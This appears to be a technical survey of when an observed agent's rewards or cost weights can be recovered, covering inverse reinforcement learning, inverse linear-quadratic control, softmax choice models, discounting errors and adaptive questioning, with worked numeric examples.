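| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible steps |

The complete policy of an optimal agent is among the least informative sources about its reward, and sample runs can reveal even less. The runs don't show what the agent would do in states it never visits, so they leave the rewards there almost unconstrained.

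Comparisons of parts of runs reveal the most about the reward, but only under a strict assumption about the noise. A person picks the better of two parts, and the chance of error is assumed to shrink in a known way as the difference in reward grows, so the size of the difference can be calculated from the error rate. Under the standard logistic formula, choosing the better part 73 percent of the time means a difference of 1, and 88 percent means a difference of 2.

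A person who never makes mistakes reveals less, because their choices show only how they rank the outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure prize and a coin toss that gives either 0 or 3 points. A sure prize of 1 point and one of 2 points both rank between the two results of the toss. But the toss averages 1.5 points, so it is better than the 1-point prize and worse than the 2-point prize. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues do not count error-free comparisons among the kinds of data that are always enough to compute an optimal policy.

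Most of the other sources suffice for this purpose in a fixed environment. A source suffices if all the rewards consistent with its data give the same result in the intended use. This test also shows when two sources complement each other. For example, expected returns rule out shaping but don't determine how the reward is divided among outcomes. Exact totals of complete runs determine this division, though they leave some shaping possible, so an observer with both sources knows more than with either alone.

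Errors in the recovered reward matter much more when the environment changes. Suppose the floor in the corridor with a finish is slippery, so the step from the start to the middle succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at the start. A reward of 5 for success and −20 for slipping averages zero, so it fits the agent's behavior as well as the true reward of zero for both. If the floor then dried, the step would always succeed, and an agent trained on the alternative reward would earn 5 points each time it stepped from the start to the middle. Walking back and forth between the two forever would be worth about 26 points, against 14 for going to the finish, so the agent would never finish.

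Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change. For each affected state and action, and for any number, some reward function fits the old data and gives that number as the expected reward in the new environment. They point out that this result relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. An observer who can justify limiting the reward to a short list of state features, such as shade and water, would not face this problem.

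### If the aim is only to copy

This may not matter if the observer only wants to reproduce the behavior, since matching the expert's vector return is enough for that. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets the "reward" in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the strategies the learner has tried so far.

The objection holds for a fixed environment if the reward makes the observed behavior clearly best, which an all-zero reward does not. The margin rule is useful in this setting because it selects a reward under which the observed actions do better than the alternatives, though it reveals little about the agent's motives.

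A model can also succeed on a large scale without meaningful weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Better routes are useful whether or not each parameter corresponds to something travelers want.

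Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless consider it crucial to find the true preferences when the aim is to understand an agent's motives. Finding them is also crucial for predicting behavior when the options change, as with the cheaper taxi. In the never-ending corridor, agents with rewards of (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1) behave identically. If they could choose between staying in the middle for good and a fair coin toss that sends them to state 1 or state 3 for good, the first agent would take the toss and the second would stay in the middle. A copy of their behavior in the corridor can't be used to predict which option each would choose.

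Economists often face questions of this kind. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars and has rarely changed it much. A model that only reproduced what Danes bought under the high tax could not predict what they would buy under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on gasoline could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast is uncertain if several sets of preferences fit the purchases under the high tax.

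## A linear controller that trades error against effort

The agents in the corridor and the grid had only a few possible moves, and most small changes in their rewards didn't change any of the moves they made. A ship's autopilot can turn the rudder by any angle. If it puts slightly more weight on staying on course, it turns the rudder slightly further, which can make its weights much easier to recover.

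Control engineers studied such agents long before the work on corridors and grids. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy, looked for the criteria that lead to it, and solved some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the costs under which a given control law is optimal. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the field has its roots in Kalman's question.

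Kalman's agent is a linear-quadratic regulator. It steers a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the agent's action, which engineers call the input. The agent minimizes a weighted sum of two objectives, squared error and squared effort. The best policy is also linear, so the input is the state multiplied by a constant called the gain.

### From the gain to the weights

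Let x be the error, such as the number of degrees off course, and u the correction, so that the next error is x' = x + u. The agent minimizes the sum of q x² + r u² over infinitely many steps, without discounting. The observer sees the agent always choose u = −kx, which leaves a fraction 1 − k of the error after each step.

Doubling the starting error doubles every later error and correction and so quadruples the total cost. The cost from x onward is therefore p x² for some number p, and the agent picks the u that minimizes

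q x² + r u² + p(x + u)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −x × p/(p + r), so k = p/(p + r), or p = rk/(1 − k). The number p must also equal the cost of one step plus the cost of the error that remains, both for a starting error of 1:

p = q + rk² + p(1 − k)².

Substituting rk/(1 − k) for p and solving for q gives

q/r = k²/(1 − k).

A gain of 0.5 means q/r = 0.5, and a gain of 0.9 means q/r = 8.1. An agent with a gain of 0.9 would accept up to 8.1 more units of squared effort to avoid one unit of squared error. Each gain between 0 and 1 corresponds to a different ratio, so the gain determines q/r exactly.

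The table gives the totals over a run that starts with an error of 1.

| Gain | Total squared error | Total squared effort | q/r from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 8.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 3.00 | −4.5 |

For gains between 0 and 1, the two totals trace a smooth, curved front, so the weights can be recovered exactly, as they were on the quarter circle. But when the gain is close to 1, the result is sensitive to small mistakes in measuring it. A gain of 0.98 means a ratio of 48 and a gain of 0.99 means a ratio of 98, so misreading the gain by one hundredth may double the inferred weight on error.

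### Gains that no weights explain

With a gain between 1 and 2, the agent overshoots the target at every step, but the error still shrinks. The formula then gives a negative ratio. No admissible weights fit a gain of 1.5 because, as the table shows, it produces the same total squared error as a gain of 0.5 but takes nine times the squared effort, so it is not Pareto-optimal. At a gain of exactly 1, the agent removes the whole error in one step, which is optimal only if effort has zero weight.

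An observer who allows negative weights can explain the gain of 1.5, but only as the behavior of an agent rewarded for effort. With a weight of 4.5 on squared error and −1 on squared effort, this gain is optimal among policies that bring the error to zero. Without that requirement, the agent would make the error grow forever to have more to correct.

Kalman worked in continuous time, where the agent adjusts its input at every moment. If the error changes at the rate u, the formula becomes q/r = k², so every positive gain k is optimal for some weights. For systems with several states and one input, Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if its return difference has an absolute value of at least 1 at all frequencies. The return difference compares a test signal entering the feedback loop with the signal that comes back. At frequencies where its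 absolute value is below 1, the feedback amplifies disturbances.

This test rejects some controllers that work. Suppose a cart's acceleration equals the input, and the controller sets the input to −k1 × position − k2 × velocity. Any two positive gains bring the cart to rest at the target, but the test requires k2² ≥ 2k1. With both gains equal to 1, the cart oscillates too much for the controller to be optimal under any quadratic cost. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a criterion for single-input discrete-time systems and discusses how they differ from continuous-time ones.

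### Two states and one input

With several states, the cost of a step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where x and u are lists of numbers and Q and R are symmetric matrices. The diagonal entries of these matrices weight squares, such as squared velocity, and the off-diagonal entries weight products, such as position times velocity.

With n states and m inputs, the gain has nm entries, while Q has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries and R has m(m + 1)/2. Scaling Q and R by the same factor doesn't change the gain, so the observer has one fewer unknown than there are independent entries in Q and R. With two states and one input, the gain has two entries and there are three unknowns. With six states and two inputs, it has 12 entries and there are 23 unknowns.

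Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, give an example that one can read as a cart moving in steps. The input changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position:

next velocity = velocity + input

next position = position + velocity.

If the agent minimizes position² + input², its best policy is input = −1.25 × velocity − 0.48 × position. The same policy is best for every cost of the form

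position² + α(velocity² + 2 × position × velocity) + input²,

with α anywhere from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the agent seems not to mind speed at all. At α = 0.9 it seems to mind a unit of squared speed almost as much as a unit of squared distance.

The extra term equals α × (next position² − present position²), so it is potential shaping with a multiple of the squared position as the potential. It leaves the best policy unchanged because the cart ends at the target, where the potential is zero. Zhang and Ringh study agents that minimize average cost per step under random disturbances, and for these agents the term averages to zero.

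They also prove when this happens in general, assuming R is known. If the system has as many inputs as states, the gain determines Q. If it has fewer inputs, the gain never determines a Q that assigns a positive cost to every state other than the target. Comparing the number of entries in the gain and Q would miss some of these cases. For example, with three states and two inputs, both have six distinct entries, yet one number in Q remains free.

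### Diagonal weights

Engineers can restrict Q and R to diagonal matrices, which returns the problem to one weight per squared quantity. For the cart, this restores uniqueness, because every member of the family except α = 0 includes a product of position and velocity. Let k1 be the gain on velocity, k2 the gain on position and D = 1 − k1 + k2. The two exchange rates with effort are then

position: k2²/D

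velocity: (k1² − k1k2 − 2k2)/D.

For the gains 1.25 and 0.48, these come to 1 and 0, up to rounding.

The restriction is an assumption about the agent, and if it is wrong, the answer can be wrong too. If the true cost is position² + 0.4 × velocity² + position × velocity + input², the formula returns a velocity weight of −0.1. The observer might conclude that the agent is irrational or likes speed, when the agent is actually minimizing an ordinary quadratic cost.

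Restricting the weights to a diagonal matrix does not always make them recoverable, either. Suppose a warehouse manager orders goods each day based on how far today's stock is from its target and how far yesterday's was. Today's deviation becomes yesterday's a day later, so every deviation after the start counts once under each weight. The manager's orders therefore depend only on the sum of the two weights, so (1, 3) leads to the same orders as (2, 2). The gain has as many entries as there are exchange rates to find, two, but it determines only their sum.

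### Runs with a deadline

A deadline can remove the ambiguity. If the run stops after a fixed number of steps, the cart may not end at position zero, so the extra term rewards or penalizes the agent for where the cart ends up. The agent's gains then change as the deadline approaches, and α can be recovered from how they change. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that the changing closed-loop behavior (how each state leads to the next under the agent's control) determines Q if the run covers at least n + 2 points in time.

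This can hold only if the observer knows the cost of the final state. Otherwise, a change in the final cost could exactly offset the extra term. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) treats the final cost as unknown and finds that the matrices Q that fit a given controller form a closed, bounded and convex set, which may contain more than one matrix. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) makes the final cost a fixed multiple of Q and derives an index for normalized costs of a given structure. A positive index guarantees a unique answer, and the converse also holds if Q assigns a positive cost to every state other than the target.

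### A planner that starts over at every step

Many controllers plan a limited number of steps ahead, carry out only the first action, and then plan again from the state they reach. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. The observer sees only the first action of each plan and needs to know how long the plans are to recover q/r. In the one-state system, a gain of 0.5 means q/r = 1 if the agent plans one step ahead, 0.62 if it plans two, 0.53 if it plans three and 0.5 if it plans without limit.

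In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the length of the plans. The cost function may include linear terms, such as a penalty proportional to effort, as well as quadratic ones. The first action of each plan is then a constant offset plus a gain times the state.

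A cost fits an observation if some optimal plan under that cost starts with the observed action. Jin and colleagues prove that the observations identify the true cost if and only if no other admissible cost fits them all. This is close to the definition of identifiability, but it is useful in practice because the conditions for a cost to fit are polynomial equations. When only finitely many costs fit, software can list them.

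An observer can recover at most Km unknown numbers from K observations, and never more than m(n + 1), or mn if the cost has no linear terms, however many observations there are. For one state and one input, a cost with linear terms has three unknowns after normalization, but the policy consists of only two numbers, a slope and an offset, so more observations cannot determine all three unknowns.

Further observations soon stop helping. A new state adds nothing if it lies in the affine hull of the observed states, which is the line through two states, the plane through three, and so on. Without linear terms, the target also counts as an observed state, because the agent does nothing there. Two observations of the cart are then enough to learn everything its behavior can reveal, unless position and velocity are in the same proportion in both.

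If only the linear terms are unknown, one observation gives all the available information about them, but this is never enough to recover the linear terms on both state and effort. Suppose a heater plans one step ahead and keeps a room warmer than its quadratic costs alone would justify. A bonus per degree and a subsidy per unit of heating shift its actions in the same way, so the observer can learn only their sum.

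Jin and colleagues also prove that every cost that fits the observations predicts the correct first action throughout the affine hull, and at every state if only the linear terms are unknown. Outside the hull, the error is at most the distance to the hull multiplied by the size of the difference between the inferred and true gains. An observer who doesn't know the true gain can compute this bound only with a separate limit on that difference. These results assume that the dynamics and the length of the plans stay the same.

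They simulated an agent that controlled a system with two states and one input and planned 10 steps ahead. From eight observed actions, with R known, they inferred Q and predicted the first action at 1,000 new states for an agent that planned four or two steps ahead. They compared these predictions with those from copying the gain and from a method that treats the eight actions as parts of a single plan. The table gives the average errors.

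| Method | 4 steps, exact data | 2 steps, exact data | 4 steps, 5% noise | 2 steps, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer Q from repeated plans | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Infer Q from a single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Copy the gain | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

The copied gain did worst because it does not change when plans get shorter. The errors in the first row with exact data are not due to noise. The gain supplies only two numbers for Q's three unknown entries, so the method was not guaranteed to find the true Q, and it did not find it. With plans of the original length and exact data, the Q it found and the copied gain would both have predicted every action correctly.

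## An agent that sometimes takes the worse option

A controller reveals its weights because it can turn the rudder slightly further when the weights change. An agent with four ways to get to work has no actions in between, but it can still respond gradually if it doesn't always take the best option. The better an option becomes, the more often the agent takes it. Its choice frequencies then show how much better one option is than another, whereas a perfect optimizer's choices show only which is better.

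### Reading weights from frequencies

The standard model of this behavior is the softmax agent. It takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(score/λ), where the score is the weighted sum of the objectives and λ is the temperature. At a very high temperature the agent takes all options about equally often, and near zero it almost always takes the best one. For two options A and B, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

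log(P(A)/P(B)) = w·(A − B)/λ.

The left side is the log-odds of A over B, which the observer can calculate from the frequencies.

Suppose A scores 1 unit more than B on the first objective and 1 unit less on the second, and the agent takes A 73 percent of the time. The log-odds are about 1, so w1 − w2 = λ. In another choice, A scores 1 unit more on the first objective and 2 units less on the second, and the agent takes A half the time. The log-odds are zero, so w1 = 2w2. Together these equations give w1 = 2λ and w2 = λ, a ratio of 2:1.

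The method would work even if the second choice weren't a tie. If A had scored 2 units more and 1 unit less, the agent would have taken it 95 percent of the time, for log-odds of 3, and the observer would have found the same weights. A perfect optimizer would have taken A every time in both this modified choice and the first one, so the observer would have learned only that w1 is positive and at least as large as w2.

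The overall scale of the weights still can't be separated from the temperature. An agent with weights (2, 1) and a temperature of 1 behaves exactly like one with weights (20, 10) and a temperature of 10. If one person's choices are more evenly split than another's, that person may care less about the objectives or choose less carefully.

Suppose the commuter from the first example values a minute at 50 cents and has a temperature of $5.

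| Option | Score in dollars | Share of mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Subway | −23 | 56% |
| Bus | −29 | 17% |
| Shared ride | −30 | 14% |
| Taxi | −30.5 | 13% |

Let r be the unknown value of a minute in dollars. The log-odds of the subway over the taxi are 1.5, so (20 − 25r)/λ = 1.5. The log-odds of the subway over the bus are 1.2, so (1 + 10r)/λ = 1.2. The only solution is r = 0.50 and λ = 5. An observer who saw the commuter take the subway every morning could conclude only that r was between zero and 80 cents. The second equation is available only because the commuter sometimes takes the bus, which a perfect optimizer would never do. The observer can check the model with a third equation, from the shared ride, (12 − 10r)/λ = 1.4, which the solution also satisfies.

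With perfect data, any temperature above zero gives the same answer. In practice, a very consistent commuter's weights are hard to infer. At a temperature of 50 cents, the log-odds of the subway over the taxi rise to 15, and the commuter takes a taxi about once for every 3 million subway rides.

The same choice frequencies can imply different weights for different kinds of agent. A perfect optimizer that takes P = (10, 2) nine times in ten and Q = (8, 6) otherwise is indifferent between them, so its exchange rate is exactly 2. A softmax agent with the same choice frequencies has 2w1 − 4w2 = 2.2λ, so it prefers P and its exchange rate is above 2.

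### Two explanations for the randomness

One explanation is that the agent values randomness itself. Suppose it chooses probabilities q to maximize its expected score plus λ times their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With x_a as the score of option a, it maximizes

Σ q_a x_a − λ Σ q_a log q_a.

Setting the derivative to zero, with a constant η that makes the probabilities sum to 1, gives x_a − λ log q_a − λ − η = 0. Each q_a is therefore proportional to exp(x_a/λ), which is the softmax rule.

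The other explanation is that the agent always takes the best option, but that option can look worse to the observer because the agent also cares about things the observer cannot see. The commuter may take a taxi only when it rains or there is luggage to carry. Economists model this by adding a random shock to each option's score. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale λ, the choice probabilities again follow the softmax rule.

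Economists call the version with several steps dynamic discrete choice, and their work on it goes back at least to John Rust's papers of the 1980s. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that it is the same model as inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. If the shocks have mean zero and the scales match, both agents have the same policy and produce the same distribution of runs, so no amount of behavior in a fixed environment can show which explanation is correct.

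### Choices that lead to other choices

When choices have later consequences, the agent compares long-run values instead of immediate scores. Let f(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let V(s) be the value of being in state s, including future entropy bonuses. The long-run value of an action is Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s')], where s' is the next state. The agent takes the action with probability

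π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The observer knows every term on the right side of the formula except V. The central theorem of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* is that the policy contains no information about V. Replacing V with any function v in the formula gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward has the value function v and follows the observed policy.

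To prove this, choose any v, define f by the formula, and let V be the actual value function for that reward. Since the probabilities sum to 1, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Substituting the formula for f shows that the gap g = (V − v)/λ satisfies

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

The right side is an average over the agent's actions. In the state where g is largest, this average is at most exp(γ max g), so max g ≤ γ max g. Because γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. Therefore g is zero everywhere, and V = v.

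The three-state corridor without an end shows how different the possible rewards can be. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, all three rewards in the table make the agent step right exactly half the time in state 1 and exactly 75 percent of the time in states 2 and 3.

| Assumption | Rewards for stepping left from states 1, 2, 3 | Rewards for stepping right from states 1, 2, 3 |
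|---|---|---|
| Only shade in state 1 and water in state 3 count | 0.69, 0, 1.22 | 0.69, 0, 1.22 |
| Every state has the same value, zero | −0.69, −1.39, −1.39 | −0.69, −0.29, −0.29 |
| Stepping left is always worth zero | 0, 0, 0 | −0.62, −0.09, 0.54 |

In the first row, the agent is heading for water. In the second, it doesn't care where it ends up but prefers some steps to others. In the third, it most likes pushing against the wall at the end. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out that many methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent like the one in the second row.

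With n states and k actions, the observer has n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state, which is the value v(s). In the corridor, the observer has three independent frequencies and six unknown rewards.

The remaining freedom in the reward is potential shaping, with −v as the potential. Skalse and Abate prove that, as a result, every reward that fits a softmax agent's behavior ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. A perfect optimizer's behavior shows which policies are best, but generally not how the others rank.

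### When the objectives are known

An observer with a list of objectives can replace f(s, a) with w·f(s, a), where f(s, a) is now the list of scores. The formula becomes

λ log π(a|s) = w·f(s, a) − V(s) + γE[V(s')].

This gives one linear equation for each state and action, with d unknown weights and n unknown values. If two weight vectors fit, subtracting their equations shows that their difference u satisfies u·f(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s')] for some function v. An observer who knows the temperature can therefore recover the weights if and only if no nonzero combination of the objectives equals a shaping term. If the temperature is unknown, the observer can still recover the ratios between the weights.

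A computer can check this condition by finding the rank of a matrix with one row for each state and action, one column for each objective and one column for each state's value. The weights are unique if and only if the rank is d + n, which means that no column is a linear combination of the others. Since the matrix has n × k rows, the policy can never determine more than n × (k − 1) weights. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives linear-algebraic characterizations of several kinds of identifiability for runs of a fixed length. It also shows how to use known features of the reward to reduce the ambiguity, and demonstrates the approach on a grid world.

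If shade and water are the only objectives, the observer of the corridor can solve for both weights. The agent is indifferent between its two moves in state 1, so states 1 and 2 have the same value. The odds of 3 to 1 in states 2 and 3 mean that state 3 is worth log(3)/0.9, or 1.22, more than the others. Because the middle state has no reward, the three values must be 13.9, 13.9 and 15.1. The weights are 0.69 for shade and 1.22 for water, so shade is worth 0.57 times as much as water. If the agent were a perfect optimizer that always stepped right, the observer could conclude only that shade is worth at most 0.9 times as much as water.

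The observer can also partly test the list. If rewards depend only on the state, the log-odds of stepping right in state 2 must equal the sum of the log-odds in states 1 and 3. If the agent stepped right 90 percent of the time in state 2 and the other frequencies stayed the same, this equality would fail, and no weights on shade and water would fit its behavior. But the agent's randomness doesn't help with an objective that is itself a shaping term, such as the earlier measure of progress toward the goal.

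*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends these results to infinite sets of states and actions, for runs of a fixed length. The observer fits the weights by minimizing a loss, and two weight vectors produce the same behavior if and only if the loss has zero curvature in the direction of their difference. In a one-step choice, the curvature in a direction u is the variance of u·f across the options, weighted by how often the agent takes each one and divided by the temperature. For example, a toll that is the same on every route has zero variance, so its weight doesn't affect the agent's choice.

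They also show that these flat directions are the same whatever the agent's true weights are. Whether an observer can recover a softmax agent's weights therefore depends only on the environment and the list of objectives. For a perfect optimizer, the width of the range also depends on which option the weights make best. A direction with little curvature takes many more observations to estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error, measured relative to the curvature, shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observed runs.

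Economists often use a different restriction and assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. This gives one equation per state,

V(s) = f(s, a0) − λ log π(a0|s) + γE[V(s')],

where a0 is the known action and s' is the state that follows it. The equations have exactly one solution because γ is below 1, and the solution determines all the other rewards. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and associates it with Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published the classical identification result in 2002. For a shopper, the known action might be buying nothing, with a reward of zero. The shopper's choices cannot confirm that zero. If buying nothing is worse for people whose fridge is empty, the mistake carries over to the estimated rewards of everything they buy. The last row of the corridor table uses an anchor of this kind, and it gives a very different account of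 the agent from the first row.

### Runs of a fixed length

If a run ends after a known number of steps, an observer can sometimes find the reward of every action without a list of objectives or an anchor. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies runs in which the reward for an action stays the same over time and nothing follows the last step. The agent receives an entropy bonus, always starts in the same state and knows where each action leads.

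The probability of each path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. At a temperature of 1, a path that is e (about 2.7) times as common as another has a total reward 1 unit higher. The observer can therefore recover every path's total reward up to a single constant. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means recovering the reward of each action in each state up to a single constant. This requires enough different paths to solve for the individual rewards.

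Suppose a mouse moves through rooms laid out like a chessboard and must enter a neighboring room at every step, so it alternates between black and white rooms. Adding c to the reward in every black room and subtracting c/γ in every white room changes the totals of all paths from the same start by the same amount, so the observer cannot detect the change, however long the runs are. If the mouse may also stay where it is, some paths visit more black rooms than others, and the observer can detect the change.

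Kim and colleagues prove that this is the general obstacle when the agent can eventually get from any pair of state and action to any other. In that case, a weakly identifiable model becomes strongly identifiable for long enough runs if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. An equivalent condition is that, from some possible first action, the agent can reach every pair of state and action in the same number of steps, T0. Runs of 2T0 steps are then long enough. A single place where the agent can stand still satisfies the condition on loops, because standing still is a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a scientist who wants to learn what a mouse values to build a maze in which it can stay in place.

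The deadline helps here, as it did with the cart, because the observer knows that the final state gives no reward. If the reward could also change from step to step, the full ambiguity would return.

Randomness in the environment can undo this. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a completely random state. One state gives 10 more points than the others, but the agent's actions don't affect its chance of reaching that state. The agent therefore acts as it would if all states gave the same number of points, so the observer cannot learn about the extra points.

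*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives a condition that also covers random transitions and a known final reward. Each sequence of actions has a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state. When the agent can reach every state in exactly the number of steps before its last choice, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if and only if the number of linearly independent lists equals the number of states. In the corridor, runs of three steps starting from state 1 are enough.

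### If the noise has a different form

The extra information comes from the assumed link between values and frequencies. Suppose that instead of following the softmax rule, the commuter takes the best option on 80 percent of mornings and picks uniformly at random from all four on the rest. The subway then gets 85 percent of mornings and each alternative gets 5 percent. These shares are the same for every exchange rate below 80 cents a minute, so we can learn no more about the rate from them than from a perfect optimizer's choice.

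An observer who assumes a softmax agent still gets a precise answer. The equal shares of the taxi and the bus imply 20 − 25r = 1 + 10r, so r is about 54 cents, with a temperature of $2.27. This model predicts a share of 4.7 percent for the shared ride, and the true share is 5 percent. The observer would need many thousands of mornings to notice the difference. The observer would report 54 cents whether the commuter's actual rate was 5 cents or 75 cents.

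More generally, Skalse and Abate ask when an observer who assumes the wrong kind of agent still infers a reward with the right properties. If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error for the softmax models is a wrong temperature, which just rescales the reward. More errors are harmless if the reward only has to identify the best policies. One standard softmax model identifies them correctly for exactly those agents that take the best actions most often and every action sometimes.

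The commuter who sometimes chooses blindly meets this weaker condition, and a rate of 54 cents correctly makes the subway best. But if the taxi fare fell to $13, this rate would give the wrong prediction for a commuter whose actual rate was 20 cents.

Even two standard softmax models can make conflicting predictions. An agent with an entropy bonus takes its own later randomness into account. A Boltzmann-rational agent also applies the softmax rule, but it values each action as if it would choose perfectly from the next step on. Suppose one door leads to a single prize worth 1 and another leads to a choice among ten prizes worth 0 each. At a temperature of 1 and without discounting, the Boltzmann-rational agent prefers the first door. For the agent with the entropy bonus, the ten equal options are worth log(10), or about 2.3, so it takes the second door 79 percent of the time. An observer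 who mistook this agent for a Boltzmann-rational one would conclude that the ten prizes were better than the single one.

Small errors in the measured frequencies can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that when a model's policy changes continuously with the reward, a roughly correct policy does not guarantee a roughly correct reward. At a temperature of $500, the commuter takes the subway on 25.3 percent of mornings, and a commuter with exactly the opposite preferences takes it on 24.7 percent, so an error of less than one percentage point could reverse the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice and which an observer could rule out by assuming a minimum size.

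Inferring the behavioral model together with the reward doesn't solve the problem in general. Skalse and Abate report that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest joint explanation can never rule out degenerate answers. However, Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them.

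### A wrong discount factor

The observer also has to assume how much the agent discounts the future. Skalse and Abate prove that, for unrestricted rewards, even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the observer infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

The corridor with a finish and a prize of 10 shows why. Suppose a second agent receives the same prize but also gains 9,000 points for entering the middle and loses 10,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss one step later counts as 9,000 and cancels the gain, so both agents behave identically. With a discount factor of 0.91, the loss counts as 9,100, so the second agent would lose about 91 points overall by going to the finish and would do better to stay at the start. If the true factor is 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.91 sees identical behavior and infers the same reward for both agents, which must be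 wrong for at least one of them.

The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities, such as the chance of slipping on the slippery floor.

These worst cases occur only when large rewards almost cancel, and a short list of objectives can rule them out. In the corridor with shade and water, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 estimates that shade is worth 0.562 times as much as water instead of 0.568. A large error still matters, since assuming 0.5 would give an estimate of 0.32.

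Behavioral research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), describes people better than a constant discount factor does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home at any stage. With k = 1, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

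The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its first plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will go home and doesn't buy. An observer watching the naive agent and assuming ordinary discounting and perfect choices would have to conclude that the agent doesn't mind paying for memberships.

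Knowing the correct discounting rule isn't enough to determine the agent's rewards. A naive softmax agent with a temperature of 1 buys the membership 73 percent of the time and, after buying it, exercises 27 percent of the time. At least two sets of rewards would produce these frequencies.

| | Buying | Exercising | Afterwards | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
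| Second agent | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The first agent wants the benefits of exercise but is put off by the immediate effort. The second enjoys buying memberships and suffers after exercising. An adviser using a constant discount factor of 0.9 would recommend that the first buy the membership and exercise, and that the second buy it and go home.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment that is certain to end, for every true reward there is another reward that leads to the same softmax behavior under the agent's own discounting rule but to different best policies under a constant discount factor. The exception is when the two discounting rules give the next step the same relative weight. The adviser therefore cannot tell from the agent's visits to the gym which recommendation is right.

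## One agent watched in several environments

A commuter who takes the subway every morning shows only that they value a minute at between zero and 80 cents. If the commuter always chooses the best option, a thousand more mornings at the same fares would not narrow this range, but a new option could. Suppose the observer adds an express train that costs $4 more than the subway and saves 10 minutes. The commuter's choice would then halve the range, because someone who takes the express values a minute at 40 cents or more, and someone who stays on the subway values it at 40 cents or less.

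### Halving the range

If the commuter took the express, the observer can raise the surcharge to $6, which moves the tie point to 60 cents. Each further question halves the remaining range. After ten questions the range is 80/2^10 cents wide, or about 0.08 cents, which is roughly a thousandth of its original width, but no finite number of questions narrows it to a single value.

In general, the observer offers two options that differ by 1 unit of the first objective and m units of the second, where m is the middle of the current range for w1/w2. A tie point outside the range is useless because the observer already knows which option the agent will choose. Choosing each question after seeing the last answer therefore narrows the range faster. With ten evenly spaced tie points fixed in advance, the range would shrink only to an eleventh of its original width, or about 7 cents.

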